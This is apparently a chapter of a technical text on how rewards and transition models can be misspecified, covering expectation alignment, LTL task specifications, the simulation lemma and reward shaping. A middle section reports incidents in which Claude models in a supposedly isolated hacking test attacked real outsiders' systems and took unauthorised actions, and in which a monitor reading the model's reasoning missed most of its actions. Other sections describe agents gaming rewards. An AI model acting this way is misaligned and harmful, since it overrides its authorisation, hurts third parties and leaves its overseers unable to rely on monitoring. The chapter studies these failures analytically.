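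In 2021 Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily a tool for analysis. He said that building current systems as solutions to such games would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, because methods for tracking uncertainty about goals were not good enough. He expected more benefit from designing systems for continuing supervision, so that people can correct a system's inferences after deployment.

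## The view that the task is the expected behaviour and not the reward

An agent that treats the written reward as evidence still assumes that a true reward exists. Mechergui and Sreedharan doubt that there always is one. In their account, a supervisor starts with the behaviour they want, such as coffee on the desk and no robot in the server room, and then looks for a reward that should produce it, given what they believe about the office and the robot. The reward therefore expresses the task only together with those beliefs, and if they are false, it may produce different behaviour.

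### Two models of one office

Mechergui and Sreedharan call their framework expectation alignment. They use "domain" to mean everything in an MDP except the reward, and they work with two domains. The agent plans with $D^R$, which they assume is accurate. $D^H$ contains the supervisor's beliefs about the agent and its surroundings. For simplicity, the two domains have the same states and starting state, but they may differ in the available actions, the transition model and the discount factor.

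An expectation is a limit on how often a policy visits some set of states $S_e$. With $x^{\pi}(s)$ for the discounted frequency with which policy $\pi$ visits state $s$, the two most useful kinds are

$$\sum_{s\in S_e} x^{\pi}(s) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{s\in S_e} x^{\pi}(s) > 0 .$$

The first inequality forbids the states, and the second requires a visit to at least one of them. People don't have such inequalities in mind when they wish for something. The claim is only that many wishes can be written this way, including wishes about the order of visits if the state records where the agent has been.

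Giving the agent the expectations instead of a reward may not be simpler, because the list could be very long even when the reward is a few lines of code. The list may also be incomplete, because supervisors leave out whatever they think cannot happen. For example, a supervisor who doesn't know that a robot can jump onto the table won't forbid it.

A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy that the supervisor thinks the agent might choose under it satisfies all the expectations in $D^H$. A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if at least one of its optimal policies in $D^R$ violates an expectation there. The supervisor has therefore checked a misspecified reward against their own picture of the world and found nothing wrong. The definition does not cover ordinary bugs in the reward code.

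### The reversed switches

An agent faces two switches, A and B. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can do nothing more in either. The supervisor wants the agent to reach the safe state and believes that switch A leads there, when it is actually B.

Rewards in this framework depend on the state and the action, so the only relevant rewards are $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, for pressing switch A and switch B. The supervisor will think the reward is right only if $r(A) > r(B)$, because the agent should then press A, but the reward actually works only if $r(B) > r(A)$. No reward can satisfy both conditions, even though the agent could easily reach the safe state.

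From this example Mechergui and Sreedharan derive the theorem that, for some pairs of domains and some expectations, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. They conclude that it makes no sense to look for one true reward that holds in both domains, and that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design. The supervisor would reject the reward that works, because they believe it sends the agent to the unsafe state. But the expectation of ending up safe means the same thing in both domains. The agent should therefore look for a policy that satisfies the expectations in the real domain, or recognise that none exists.

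The conclusion is broader than the proof supports. If the reward can depend on the state the agent reaches, the supervisor can give 1 for reaching the safe state and 0 for anything else. The supervisor will expect the agent to reach safety by pressing A. The agent will press B instead, which may surprise the supervisor, but it will end up safe as expected. The example still shows that a reward for actions fails when its author is wrong about what the actions do.

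### Asking about what the supervisor took for granted

The agent receives only a reward, so it has to infer the person's expectations from it. Mechergui and Sreedharan give an algorithm for expectations that either forbid or require single states. Assuming that high-reward states are required and low-reward states are forbidden would be unreliable, because people also use rewards to hint at how to do a task, and they don't bother to reward what they consider inevitable.

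The algorithm instead computes the optimal policies for the written reward in the supervisor's model. The supervisor would have rejected the reward if any of these policies visited a forbidden state or avoided a required one. So the only states that might be forbidden are those that no optimal policy visits, and the only states that might be required are those that every optimal policy visits.

Suppose the coffee robot's supervisor believes that the server room is locked and that the only way to the desk is past reception. Passing reception may then be required, and entering the server room may be forbidden. But the robot knows that the server room is open and that builders have blocked the corridor at reception, so it cannot deliver the coffee and meet both possible requirements.

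To find such conflicts, the agent solves a linear program over visit frequencies in its own model. Each candidate expectation has a variable that measures how far the policy departs from it, and the program minimises the total. If the total is zero, the policy satisfies every candidate, and the agent acts without asking. Otherwise it asks about the candidates with positive departures, for example whether it has to avoid the server room. If the answer is yes, the candidate becomes a fixed constraint, and if it is no, the agent removes it. The agent repeats this until it finds a policy or establishes that there is none.

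This procedure is cautious. The robot asks only when it cannot do what the supervisor pictured. If the corridor were open, it would always walk past reception and never ask about a shortcut through the server room, however much time the shortcut would save.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of gridworld, with five random versions of each grid size. They compared it with a modified form of inverse reward design that rewarded the possibly required states, penalised the possibly forbidden ones and asked no questions. The table gives the averages for the largest grids.

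| Domain | What the supervisor's model gets wrong | Grid | Questions asked | Expectations the baseline violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | the robot can use a moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | where the obstacles are | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | which doors the robot may use | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | where the bad terrain is | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
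| Maze | which paths are open | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

The new method violated no expectations and took less than four minutes on average even on the largest grids. An older method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. The number of questions was small for grids with 81 to 144 cells, but it varied a lot between versions of the same grid.

The absence of violations follows from the set-up, which makes it less impressive. The researchers gave the agent the supervisor's exact model, and a program that knew the true expectations answered the agent's questions. If the agent were wrong about what the supervisor believed, a forbidden state could be missing from the list of candidates, and the agent would enter it without asking. The baseline also could not ask questions, so the comparison tests the value of asking as much as it tests the theory of expectations.

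In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) replace the supervisor's one known model with a set of possible ones. Their example is a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and looks forward to crossing the river and walking through the city centre, but doesn't mention either because every route they can imagine includes them. Tulli and colleagues call such unavoidable states bottlenecks. The agent collects the bottlenecks from all the models the user might have, works out which of them it can visit on one trip, and plans as few questions as possible to find out which ones the user wants to visit. The set of models may be infinite, because bottlenecks depend only on which transitions are possible and not on their exact probabilities.

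On 8-by-8 grids, planning the questions reduced their average number from nearly 12, when asking about every candidate, to about 3 in three of the four environments. It saved none in the fourth. Each configuration had only three runs, and again no people took part. The method also assumes that everything the user left unsaid is a bottleneck in the user's model, so it covers what people think is inevitable but not what they think is impossible.

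Language models do not reliably make these inferences by themselves. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave open-weight models of 24 to 70 billion parameters a planning problem, the human's mistaken version of it, and the plan the human expected. The models had to name all the human's goals, including some the human had not stated. None asked a question unprompted, although the prompt requested an answer rather than a conversation. With one wording of the prompt, the reported models named exactly the right goals in 3 to 52 percent of problems, depending on the model and the kind of problem.

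When Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions first, the results were mixed. Gemma's score rose from 13 to 42 percent on block-stacking problems, but Qwen's fell from 52 to 37 percent on problems about planetary rovers, and Qwen much more often added goals that the human didn't have. Another language model played the human and sometimes gave wrong answers, which may partly explain the mixed results. Much stronger models exist, so these results are weak evidence of what the best ones can do.

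### One task in several worlds

The switches resemble a theorem by Abel and colleagues, which shows that a task may have no single reward that works in every environment the agent might face. Unlike the switches, the theorem does not involve anyone being mistaken.

Their proof uses two environments with the same states and actions. The agent starts at random in state 1 or state 2. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, these effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, this behaviour takes the agent to state 1 and keeps it there, so state 1 must have the higher reward. In the second environment, the same behaviour takes the agent to state 2 and keeps it there, so state 2 must have the higher reward.

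This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state. If the reward can also depend on the action, giving 1 for the right action in each state and 0 for the wrong one works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar counterexamples exist for rewards on actions and on transitions, but they don't give any. They do show how to look for a common reward, by combining the linear inequalities for all the environments into one linear program. Solving it either gives a reward or shows that none exists.

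In the counterexample with the switches, the supervisor cares about a result, so a reward for results carries over to another world but a reward for actions does not. In the counterexample with two states, the task is a pattern of actions, so the reverse is true. In both cases, the reward fails because it is given for something the supervisor doesn't care about, which coincides with the right behaviour in only one world.

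### Tasks in temporal logic

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) compares the environment to a program's input, the reward to the program and the policy to its output. A good program works on every input, but a reward often needs different values when the environment changes.

In their example, the agent's task is to maximise its chance of reaching a goal without entering a bad state. Action 1 always leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action 2 leads to the goal without passing through a bad state, except that with probability $p$ the agent enters another bad state and stays there forever. Action 1 never succeeds at the task, so action 2 is right for every $p$ below 1.

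Now suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, every step in a bad state gives a penalty of $r$, and the discount factor is 0.8. Action 1 has a penalty of $r$, and being stuck has a total penalty of $(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots)r = 5r$. If $p$ is 0.1, the expected penalty for action 2 is $0.5r$, and the agent prefers it for any $r$ above 0.16. If $p$ is 0.3, the expected penalty is $1.5r$ and action 2 also reaches the goal less often than action 1, so no value of $r$, however large, will make the agent choose it. The reward depends on the expected number of steps in bad states, whereas the supervisor cares whether there are any.

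The supervisor could fix the reward by setting a penalty of 1 for the bad state on the first path and 0 for the other bad state, which gives the right choice for every $p$. But to choose these numbers, the supervisor must already know which path is hopeless.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of states. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. In LTL, the task above becomes "no bad state until the goal", and the agent maximises the probability that this formula is true. The same formula gives the right behaviour for every slip probability, and in any other environment where "bad" and "goal" are clearly defined.

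Littman and colleagues explain why this works. To plan with a formula, the agent converts it into extra states that record its progress, which here means whether it has touched a bad state. With this memory, an ordinary reward is enough. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal without having touched a bad state, and 0 otherwise, action 1 is always worth 0 and action 2 is always worth more. The formula is therefore a convenient way to find the right memory and reward, rather than an alternative to a reward.

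A task written as a logical formula can be hard to learn when the agent must also learn how its environment works. Suppose the formula is "always stay in the good state" and the agent has two actions. One keeps it there with certainty, and the other does so with a probability of 0.999 per step. The first satisfies the formula, while repeating the second is certain to fail eventually. The closer the second action's probability is to 1, the more trials the agent needs to tell the two apart, so no fixed number of trials is enough for every case. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that, in the standard framework for learning guarantees, this problem affects every formula whose truth may take unlimited time to settle. Formulas with a fixed time limit are learnable.

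Discounted rewards don't have this problem, because small changes in the transition probabilities change their value only slightly, as *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) notes. The paper also gives an algorithm with a learning guarantee for LTL. The earlier proof implies that the amount of data this algorithm needs depends on more than the size of the environment and the accuracy required.

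Littman and colleagues make the operators expire with a fixed probability at each step. If that probability is 0.1, the action that keeps the condition true with probability 0.999 per step satisfies "always" about 99 percent of the time, so a small error in the model does little harm. However, the supervisor must also choose the expiry rate, and that choice can change the task.

Suppose the coffee robot must deliver without a spill before time runs out, and the short route causes a spill one time in ten. If time runs out with probability $e$ at each step, the long route succeeds with probability $(1-e)^5$ and the short one with probability $0.9(1-e)^2$. The robot therefore takes the long route when $e$ is 3 percent but the short one when it is 4 percent. The value of $e$ at which it switches depends on the length of the corridors and the chance of a spill, so the specification is no longer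 fully independent of the environment.

A supervisor may also be unsure which formula they mean. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications*, Shah and Shah use a probability distribution over several formulas and define four ways of satisfying it, each suited to different applications. In one example, two formulas with probabilities of 5 and 15 percent are both incompatible with a third at 80 percent. An agent that satisfies as many formulas as possible follows the two unlikely ones, while an agent that weights them by probability follows the third. Each version again becomes an MDP with a larger state and an ordinary reward, though in the worst case the number of states grows exponentially with the number of formulas.

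### How far a better reward carries over

These examples support a strong reply to expectation alignment. If rewards can depend on results and the state includes the relevant history, one reward often works in both the environment the supervisor imagines and the real one. Suppose the task is to reach a goal while avoiding some forbidden states. In any finite collection of finite environments where the agent can reach the goal without risking a forbidden state, a reward for reaching the goal and a large enough penalty for entering forbidden states will work in all of them.

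The penalty has to be large enough to deter the agent from even the smallest risk it would otherwise take, and a supervisor with a wrong transition model doesn't know how small that risk is. The supervisor also has to specify which states are forbidden, and they won't forbid going through a door they believe is locked. A reward on results therefore protects against the supervisor's mistakes about how outcomes are reached, but not against outcomes they didn't imagine.

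Under expectation alignment, the agent handles the locked door because it treats any state outside the supervisor's model of the office as a reason to ask. This advantage comes from knowing the supervisor's model, and another agent with the same knowledge could use it to infer a reward on results, then plan for that reward in the real office. The two views are therefore closer than the theorem suggests. Both treat the written reward as evidence, and expectation alignment mainly adds that the author's model of the world may be wrong.

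### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system's target should be the standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than a reward or anyone's preferences.

Part of their argument is that a single number can't represent some preferences. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom may prefer neither option. They aren't necessarily indifferent, since a slightly higher income in one country might not make them prefer it. A utility function has to rank one option above the other or value them equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such gaps in their preferences, which violates the completeness axiom that exact rewards require.

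This does no harm in many tasks, because if the supervisor would accept either option, a reward that happens to favour one still leads to acceptable behaviour. But it is harmful when the choice belongs to the person. A good assistant would explain the two countries and leave the decision open, while an agent with a complete ranking has a reason to push the person towards the country it ranks higher.

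A deeper objection is that preferences themselves need explaining. People form them from reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing, and revise them as they learn or as their circumstances change. If we know only that someone chose one film over another, we can't tell whether they wanted art or a laugh, so we can't predict their next choice well. And when a person's preferences change, the preferences alone don't determine whether the assistant should serve the old ones or the new.

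Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a problem with making the reward depend on the user's current instruction. If the assistant adds up its rewards over many instructions, it gains by steering the user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. They suggest giving it no preference between sequences of instructions, so that it optimises for the current instruction but has no reason to influence the next one. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

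They accept that a single reward is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost. They also think current training already aims at role standards more than its descriptions suggest, because the people who rate a language model's answers usually judge how helpful, truthful or harmless an answer is, not how much they personally like it.

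Under expectation alignment, Mechergui and Sreedharan want the agent to meet its user's expectations, and they don't ask whether those are good for anyone else. Role standards cover this case, because a good assistant would refuse to help its user hurt someone. But a standard such as helpfulness still has to be turned into a training signal. If raters' judgements supply it, the result is another learned reward, which can have a low average error and still have large errors that a strong optimiser finds. Role standards change what the reward should approximate, and people have to agree on them first.

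## What errors in the transition model do to a correct reward

Work on expectation alignment holds that it is unsafe to check a reward separately from the transition model, because supervisors write rewards to suit their own beliefs about the world, which may be mistaken. Anyone who thinks a reward can be exact, or close enough, still has reason to check the two separately. A classic theorem seems to support this, since it adds one term for errors in the reward to another for errors in the transition model.

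### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published this theorem, the simulation lemma, in 2002. It compares two MDPs, which we can take to be the real environment and the agent's model of it. They have the same states, actions and discount factor, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. In every state, the expected rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$. The probabilities of the next state differ by at most $\epsilon_T$, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. The value of any fixed policy in the model then differs from its true value by at most

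$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) sets out the usual proof, which looks at one step at a time, before improving on it. The first term is the earlier bound on how far a reward error can shift a policy's value. The second is larger because a transition error puts up to $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability on the wrong next states, and being in a wrong state can change the value of the entire future, which is up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This can happen at every step, so the transition error is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$ twice and the reward error only once.

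With a discount factor of 0.99, the simulation lemma allows a reward error of 0.01 to shift a policy's value by up to 1 out of a possible 100, and a transition error of 0.01 to shift it by up to 49.5. The second figure is higher than the true worst case because the proof keeps adding misplaced probability at each step, even after much of the probability is already misplaced. For a transition error of 0.05, the lemma allows a shift of 247.5, although no value can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr prove an exact limit of about 33 for a transition error of 0.01 and 71 for an error of 0.05.

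An agent with a correct reward can still lose a lot when its transition model is slightly wrong. Suppose it must commit to one of two machines, each of which gives a reward of 1 per step while it runs. The new machine never breaks and is worth 100. The old one breaks down for good with a probability of 0.005 per step, so it is worth about 67. If the agent's model swaps the two, its transition error is only 0.01 for each machine, but the agent may choose the old one and lose about 33. The earlier regret bound limits the loss from a reward error of 0.01 alone to 2.

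### Why the typical loss is smaller

The worst case occurs only if all the misplaced probability moves from the best possible future to the worst and stays there. Most errors are milder. For example, a robot that expects to stop ten centimetres from a door but stops at twelve has almost the same future as if it had stopped at ten.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, give a bound that takes this into account. It applies to environments without chance, and measures the transition error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dyn}}$ as the largest distance between the predicted and the actual next state. With $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{rew}}$ for the largest reward error, the value of a policy is wrong by at most

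$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{rew}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\ell}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma k)}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dyn}}.$$

The constant $\ell$ limits how fast the reward changes from one state to a nearby one, and $k$ limits how much a gap between two states can grow in one step. Suppose $\ell$ is 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, so that the bound multiplies a reward error by 100. If gaps halve at every step, it multiplies a transition error by 196, only about twice as much. If gaps persist, with $k$ at 1, the multiplier is 9,900, which includes the same squared factor as the simulation lemma. The bound no longer applies if $\gamma k$ reaches 1, as it can at the top of a staircase, where a difference of two centimetres can lead to a fall.

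Timor and colleagues tested the bound on 525 combinations of environment, policy and flawed model. It always held, but the median ratio of the bound to the actual error was 29 in one set of control problems and 286 in a set of synthetic ones. In each set, however, the actual error came within about 0.1 percent of the bound in at least one case, so a developer can't rely on dividing the bound by 29 to estimate the error.

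### A perfect reward in a flawed model

The evidence so far supports checking the reward function and the transition model separately, provided the transition model gets the stricter check. But the simulation lemma assumes that every state in the model has a true reward to compare with, and a flawed model can produce states that never occur in the real environment and so may have no true reward.

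*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates the problem with a simple video game called Shooter. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen fires bullets at three targets near the top. The reward is −1 for each shot, 20 for hitting the middle of a target, and 10 for hitting a target anywhere else. A target explodes when hit, and the shape of the explosion shows which reward the hit earned. Someone who knows the rules could therefore write a perfect reward function that detects the two explosion shapes.

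The agent plans by simulating how the game will continue, using a transition model that predicts each pixel from a small patch of pixels around it in the previous image. The patch is too small to show both the top of a target and the bullet arriving underneath, so the model predicts a garbled explosion. The perfect reward function doesn't register this shape as a hit and gives no reward for it. In the simulated game, each shot therefore loses 1 point and hits earn nothing, so the agent has no reason to shoot.

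More data from the real game would not help, because the garbled image never appears there. A reward function could give the image any value and still be perfect in the real game. The most useful value is 20, but only because this model draws a direct hit as that image.

Talvitie's remedy is to run the model and the real game side by side with the same actions. At each step, the reward model learns to predict the real reward from the imagined image. Talvitie proves that if the average difference between the predicted and real rewards is small, the model's estimates of value are accurate, however wrong the images are. The proof assumes that the game has no randomness and that the imagined actions don't depend on what happens, as when they are chosen at random.

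In the experiment with small patches, planning with the perfect reward failed, even when the transition model had special training to keep its imagined games stable. With that training and the new reward model, the agent did about as well as one with a perfect transition model. But it was helped considerably by being able to practise in the real game from states that an optimal player would reach, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

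The remedy also makes the reward harder to check. A reward of 20 for a garbled image describes the task only when paired with the transition model that generates the image, and a better model would need a different reward. A supervisor who read this reward function without knowing the model could reasonably call it wrong.

In Shooter, the imagined states omit a reward that the agent should receive. The opposite error, imagining a reward that the agent would not receive, is more dangerous because optimisation favours actions that produce it. *WoVR* (2026) describes robots that learn inside a model that generates video of what their actions would do. Over long imagined runs, small errors accumulate until the video shows a plausible but physically impossible success, and the robot learns to pursue it. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls this model exploitation and concludes that such a model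 can only be judged together with the method that learns from it.

### Model error inside a learned reward

An error in the transition model can also distort the reward an agent learns. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that cannot observe the full state. A language model, for instance, has access to a user's words but not to their goals or what they have understood. The learner uses a transition model and a model of how states produce observations to form a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state. It then describes each history by its expected features under these beliefs and fits a reward to people's choices between histories. Errors in the models make the beliefs wrong, which in turn makes the features and the learned reward wrong.

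Suppose a tutoring program sees a pupil's answers but not whether the pupil understands. People compare lessons, and each step the pupil understands is truly worth 0.5 to them. If one lesson has two more such steps than another, the difference in reward is 1, and under the usual model of such choices, 73 percent of people prefer the lesson with more. If the program overestimates how well its explanations work, it may calculate the difference as four steps instead of two. The weight per step that best fits the choices is then 0.25 instead of 0.5, and collecting more comparisons won't correct it.

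The wrong weight also predicts people's choices perfectly, so testing the reward on new comparisons of this kind won't reveal the error. The two mistakes cancel until somebody corrects the program's model. The program then values understanding half as much as it should.

Zolnouri and Cayci bound the error in the learned reward. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound has the form

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{N}}+B\sqrt{\epsilon_b},$$

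where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\epsilon_b$ bounds the average error in the beliefs, and $A$ and $B$ depend on the problem. More comparisons shrink only the first term. Because of the square root, the belief error must fall by a factor of four to halve the second.

The form of the bound is more useful than its size, because its constants can be very large. If the total reward of a history can reach 5, for example, both constants contain a factor of about 22,000. The analysis also assumes that the world mixes (roughly, that different states lead to overlapping sets of next states), so that old mistakes in the beliefs fade. A door that stays locked or a file that stays deleted breaks this assumption. The bound therefore gives the least assurance about irreversible changes, where a supervisor would most want a guarantee. It also covers only learning from fixed records, not what happens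 once the agent acts on the learned reward and produces new histories.

### When the description of the environment is false

People can also give an agent a false model in words. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, describes four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In tests of hacking skill, Claude models were told in their prompts to find a hidden piece of information in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, the models could in fact reach the internet, and they broke into real systems belonging to outsiders.

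This looks like a harmless task combined with a wrong transition model, since actions that hurt nobody in a simulated company do harm to a real one. Anthropic first gave much the same explanation in July, saying the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September as too simple.

Anthropic's investigation of one model, Claude Mythos 5, shows why. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached this conclusion at about 1 percent of its steps. Anthropic also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and added signs that the environment was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target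 might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead with the plan in about 45 percent of replays with or without the added signs.

In an MDP, the probability that a target is real is part of the transition model, and the weight given to harming outsiders is part of the reward. As with the coffee robot's spills, we can't tell from actions alone which of the two is too low. The replays changed the evidence about the environment but not the task. The behaviour hardly changed, so the false description can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to reasoning that was biased towards continuing and to recklessness about possible harm.

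An unambiguous description did change the model's behavior. After a line stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

Another result is hard to fit into any MDP with a fixed reward and transition model. A reminder of which systems were part of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier, even though the task had not changed in between. These replays are imperfect evidence because they start from a record that contains the model's earlier actions, and the model may continue in the same way.

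The other models differed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack that company. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it go ahead much less often.

Similar behaviour can also occur without a false description of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, and that the model still took unauthorised actions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes these as sustained actions against real people and organisations.

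### Checks on a transition model

The most direct check is to run the policy in the real environment and compare its return with the return the model predicted. The simulation lemma bounds this difference. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends independent physical tests and warns against judging a policy only by its imagined return. However, a match doesn't show that the reward and the transition model are both correct, because their errors may cancel, as the coffee robot's did. Developers also need to compare the model's individual predictions with what happens in the real environment.

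Developers don't need to check the transition model everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the simulation lemma that replaces the largest transition error with the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. Checking this average takes much less work, but the result is valid for only one policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits, so developers should collect new real data and repeat the check whenever training changes the policy substantially.

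Estimating the probability of a rare event takes many trials. To be 95 percent confident that a machine's chance of breaking down is below 0.005 per step, a developer must watch it run for about 600 steps without a failure. This much testing is practical for a few dangerous actions but not for a million combinations of state and action.

The check must also cover as many steps as the agent plans ahead. Lobel and Parr's proof implies that with a transition error of 0.01, the predicted and true probabilities of being in each state overlap by at least 95 percent after ten steps. After 500 steps, the guaranteed overlap is 8 percent. To limit this error, developers often let the agent imagine only a few steps at a time, starting from real states. *WoVR* starts some imagined runs close to the moments where the robot tends to fail, so that the model reaches them before its errors build up. If a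 learned reward scores these runs, developers should test it on the imagined states too, as Talvitie did, and look for successes that don't happen in reality.

Some methods make the agent avoid regions where its model is unreliable. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes two of them. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model's predictions are uncertain, and MOReL discourages the agent from entering such regions at all. These methods help where data are scarce, but not where the model's predictions are wrong and their estimated uncertainty is low.

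A false statement in a prompt can make an agent confident that its environment is simulated, so somebody has to test the environment itself, for instance by trying to reach the internet from inside it. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for such a test. When one of Anthropic's language-model monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 percent.

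## How errors enter when instructions in words become a reward function

Even with a perfect transition model, an agent does the wrong thing if a programmer translates its instruction badly into a reward function. To translate "bring the coffee quickly without making a mess", the programmer has to decide what the instruction covers, choose features that a machine can measure, give each a weight, and write the code, and often adds hints to speed up learning. Errors can enter at every step, and some are much easier to find by testing than others.

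### From the instruction to the code

The first errors are omissions. The instruction covers speed and mess, but the person who gave it presumably also wants the coffee hot, and doesn't want the robot to push past people or take somebody else's cup. A human assistant would assume all this, but a reward function includes it only if the programmer thinks of it or asks that person. Testing reveals an omission only if the relevant situation comes up while someone is watching, so tests in an empty office won't show that the robot pushes past people.

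Next, the programmer needs a feature that stands for "mess", because no sensor measures mess directly. Suppose the feature is whether a ceiling camera detects brown patches on the floor when the robot delivers the cup. This misses coffee spilled on the desk and any patch underneath the robot, so the robot can get a clean result by parking on the stain. A test that relies on the same camera will miss the stain too, so somebody has to look at the floor. Writing the task in temporal logic wouldn't help, because the formula would still need a definition of "mess".

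Weights are harder to test. Suppose the programmer sets the spill penalty at 35 instead of the true 50. In the usual office, where the short route spills one time in ten, the robot still correctly takes the long route, because the expected penalty of 3.5 outweighs the three steps saved. Testing in that office therefore cannot reveal the error. But in an office where the short route spills 7 percent of the time, the robot takes the short route, even though under the true penalty that route is worth 4.5 and the long route 5. The two penalties lead to different choices only when the chance of a spill is between 6 and about 8.6 percent, so a tester would have to try an office in that range to find the error.

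Mistakes in the code are the easiest to find. Suppose the code subtracts the penalty at every step while the floor is wet, instead of once per spill. Even with the correct penalty of 50, the code would subtract 100 for a spill on the first of two steps. The programmer can work out by hand the correct score for each kind of trip, then run the code on recorded trips and compare the results.

The last step is adding hints. A robot that starts by moving at random may take a long time to reach the desk, so the programmer might add a bonus of 3 for every step towards it. The robot can then gain reward forever by stepping forwards and backwards, since each pair of steps earns 3 and loses 2. A programmer who checks only the score could mistake this for success, although watching the robot would reveal the problem immediately.

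### Hints that leave the task unchanged

Adding rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that lack a particular form. In the safe form, the designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the agent receives the discounted change in potential whenever it moves from a state $s$ to a state $s'$:

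$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When we add up these hints along a history of $T$ steps, everything in the middle cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on where the history starts and on where and when it ends. If the potential is zero in every state where the task can end, the hints change the value of every policy by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the optimal policies stay the same. The same is true of a task that never ends, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero.

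The coffee task has no discounting and every trip ends at the desk, so the desk can have any potential. Suppose the potential is 0 at the machine, rises along both corridors and reaches 6 at the desk. Both routes then gain 6. The total reward is 14 instead of 8 for a clean short trip and 11 instead of 5 for a long trip, so the difference is still 3. If the robot steps forwards and then backwards, the backward step cancels the bonus from the forward step, and the robot still loses 2 for walking.

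*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that this form is necessary. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other change may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora (2011) explains in another way why the safe form is harmless. Many learning algorithms estimate the return each action will bring. A learner that uses the potential for its initial estimates makes exactly the same updates as one that receives the hints as rewards, so the potential acts like a first guess that experience can correct.

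The guarantee protects the written reward even if it's wrong, so it doesn't fix a bad definition of "mess". Many designers also don't use the safe form, since useful advice can be hard to express as a potential. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses without the guarantee.

### Rewarding a means as if it were the goal

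Bonuses go wrong most seriously when they reward a means as if it were the goal. In chess, as Van Roy points out, a player protects the queen only because doing so helps them win. A position with a safe queen has a high value because it is likely to lead to a win, but it has no reward of its own, so a designer who gives it one has confused reward with value.

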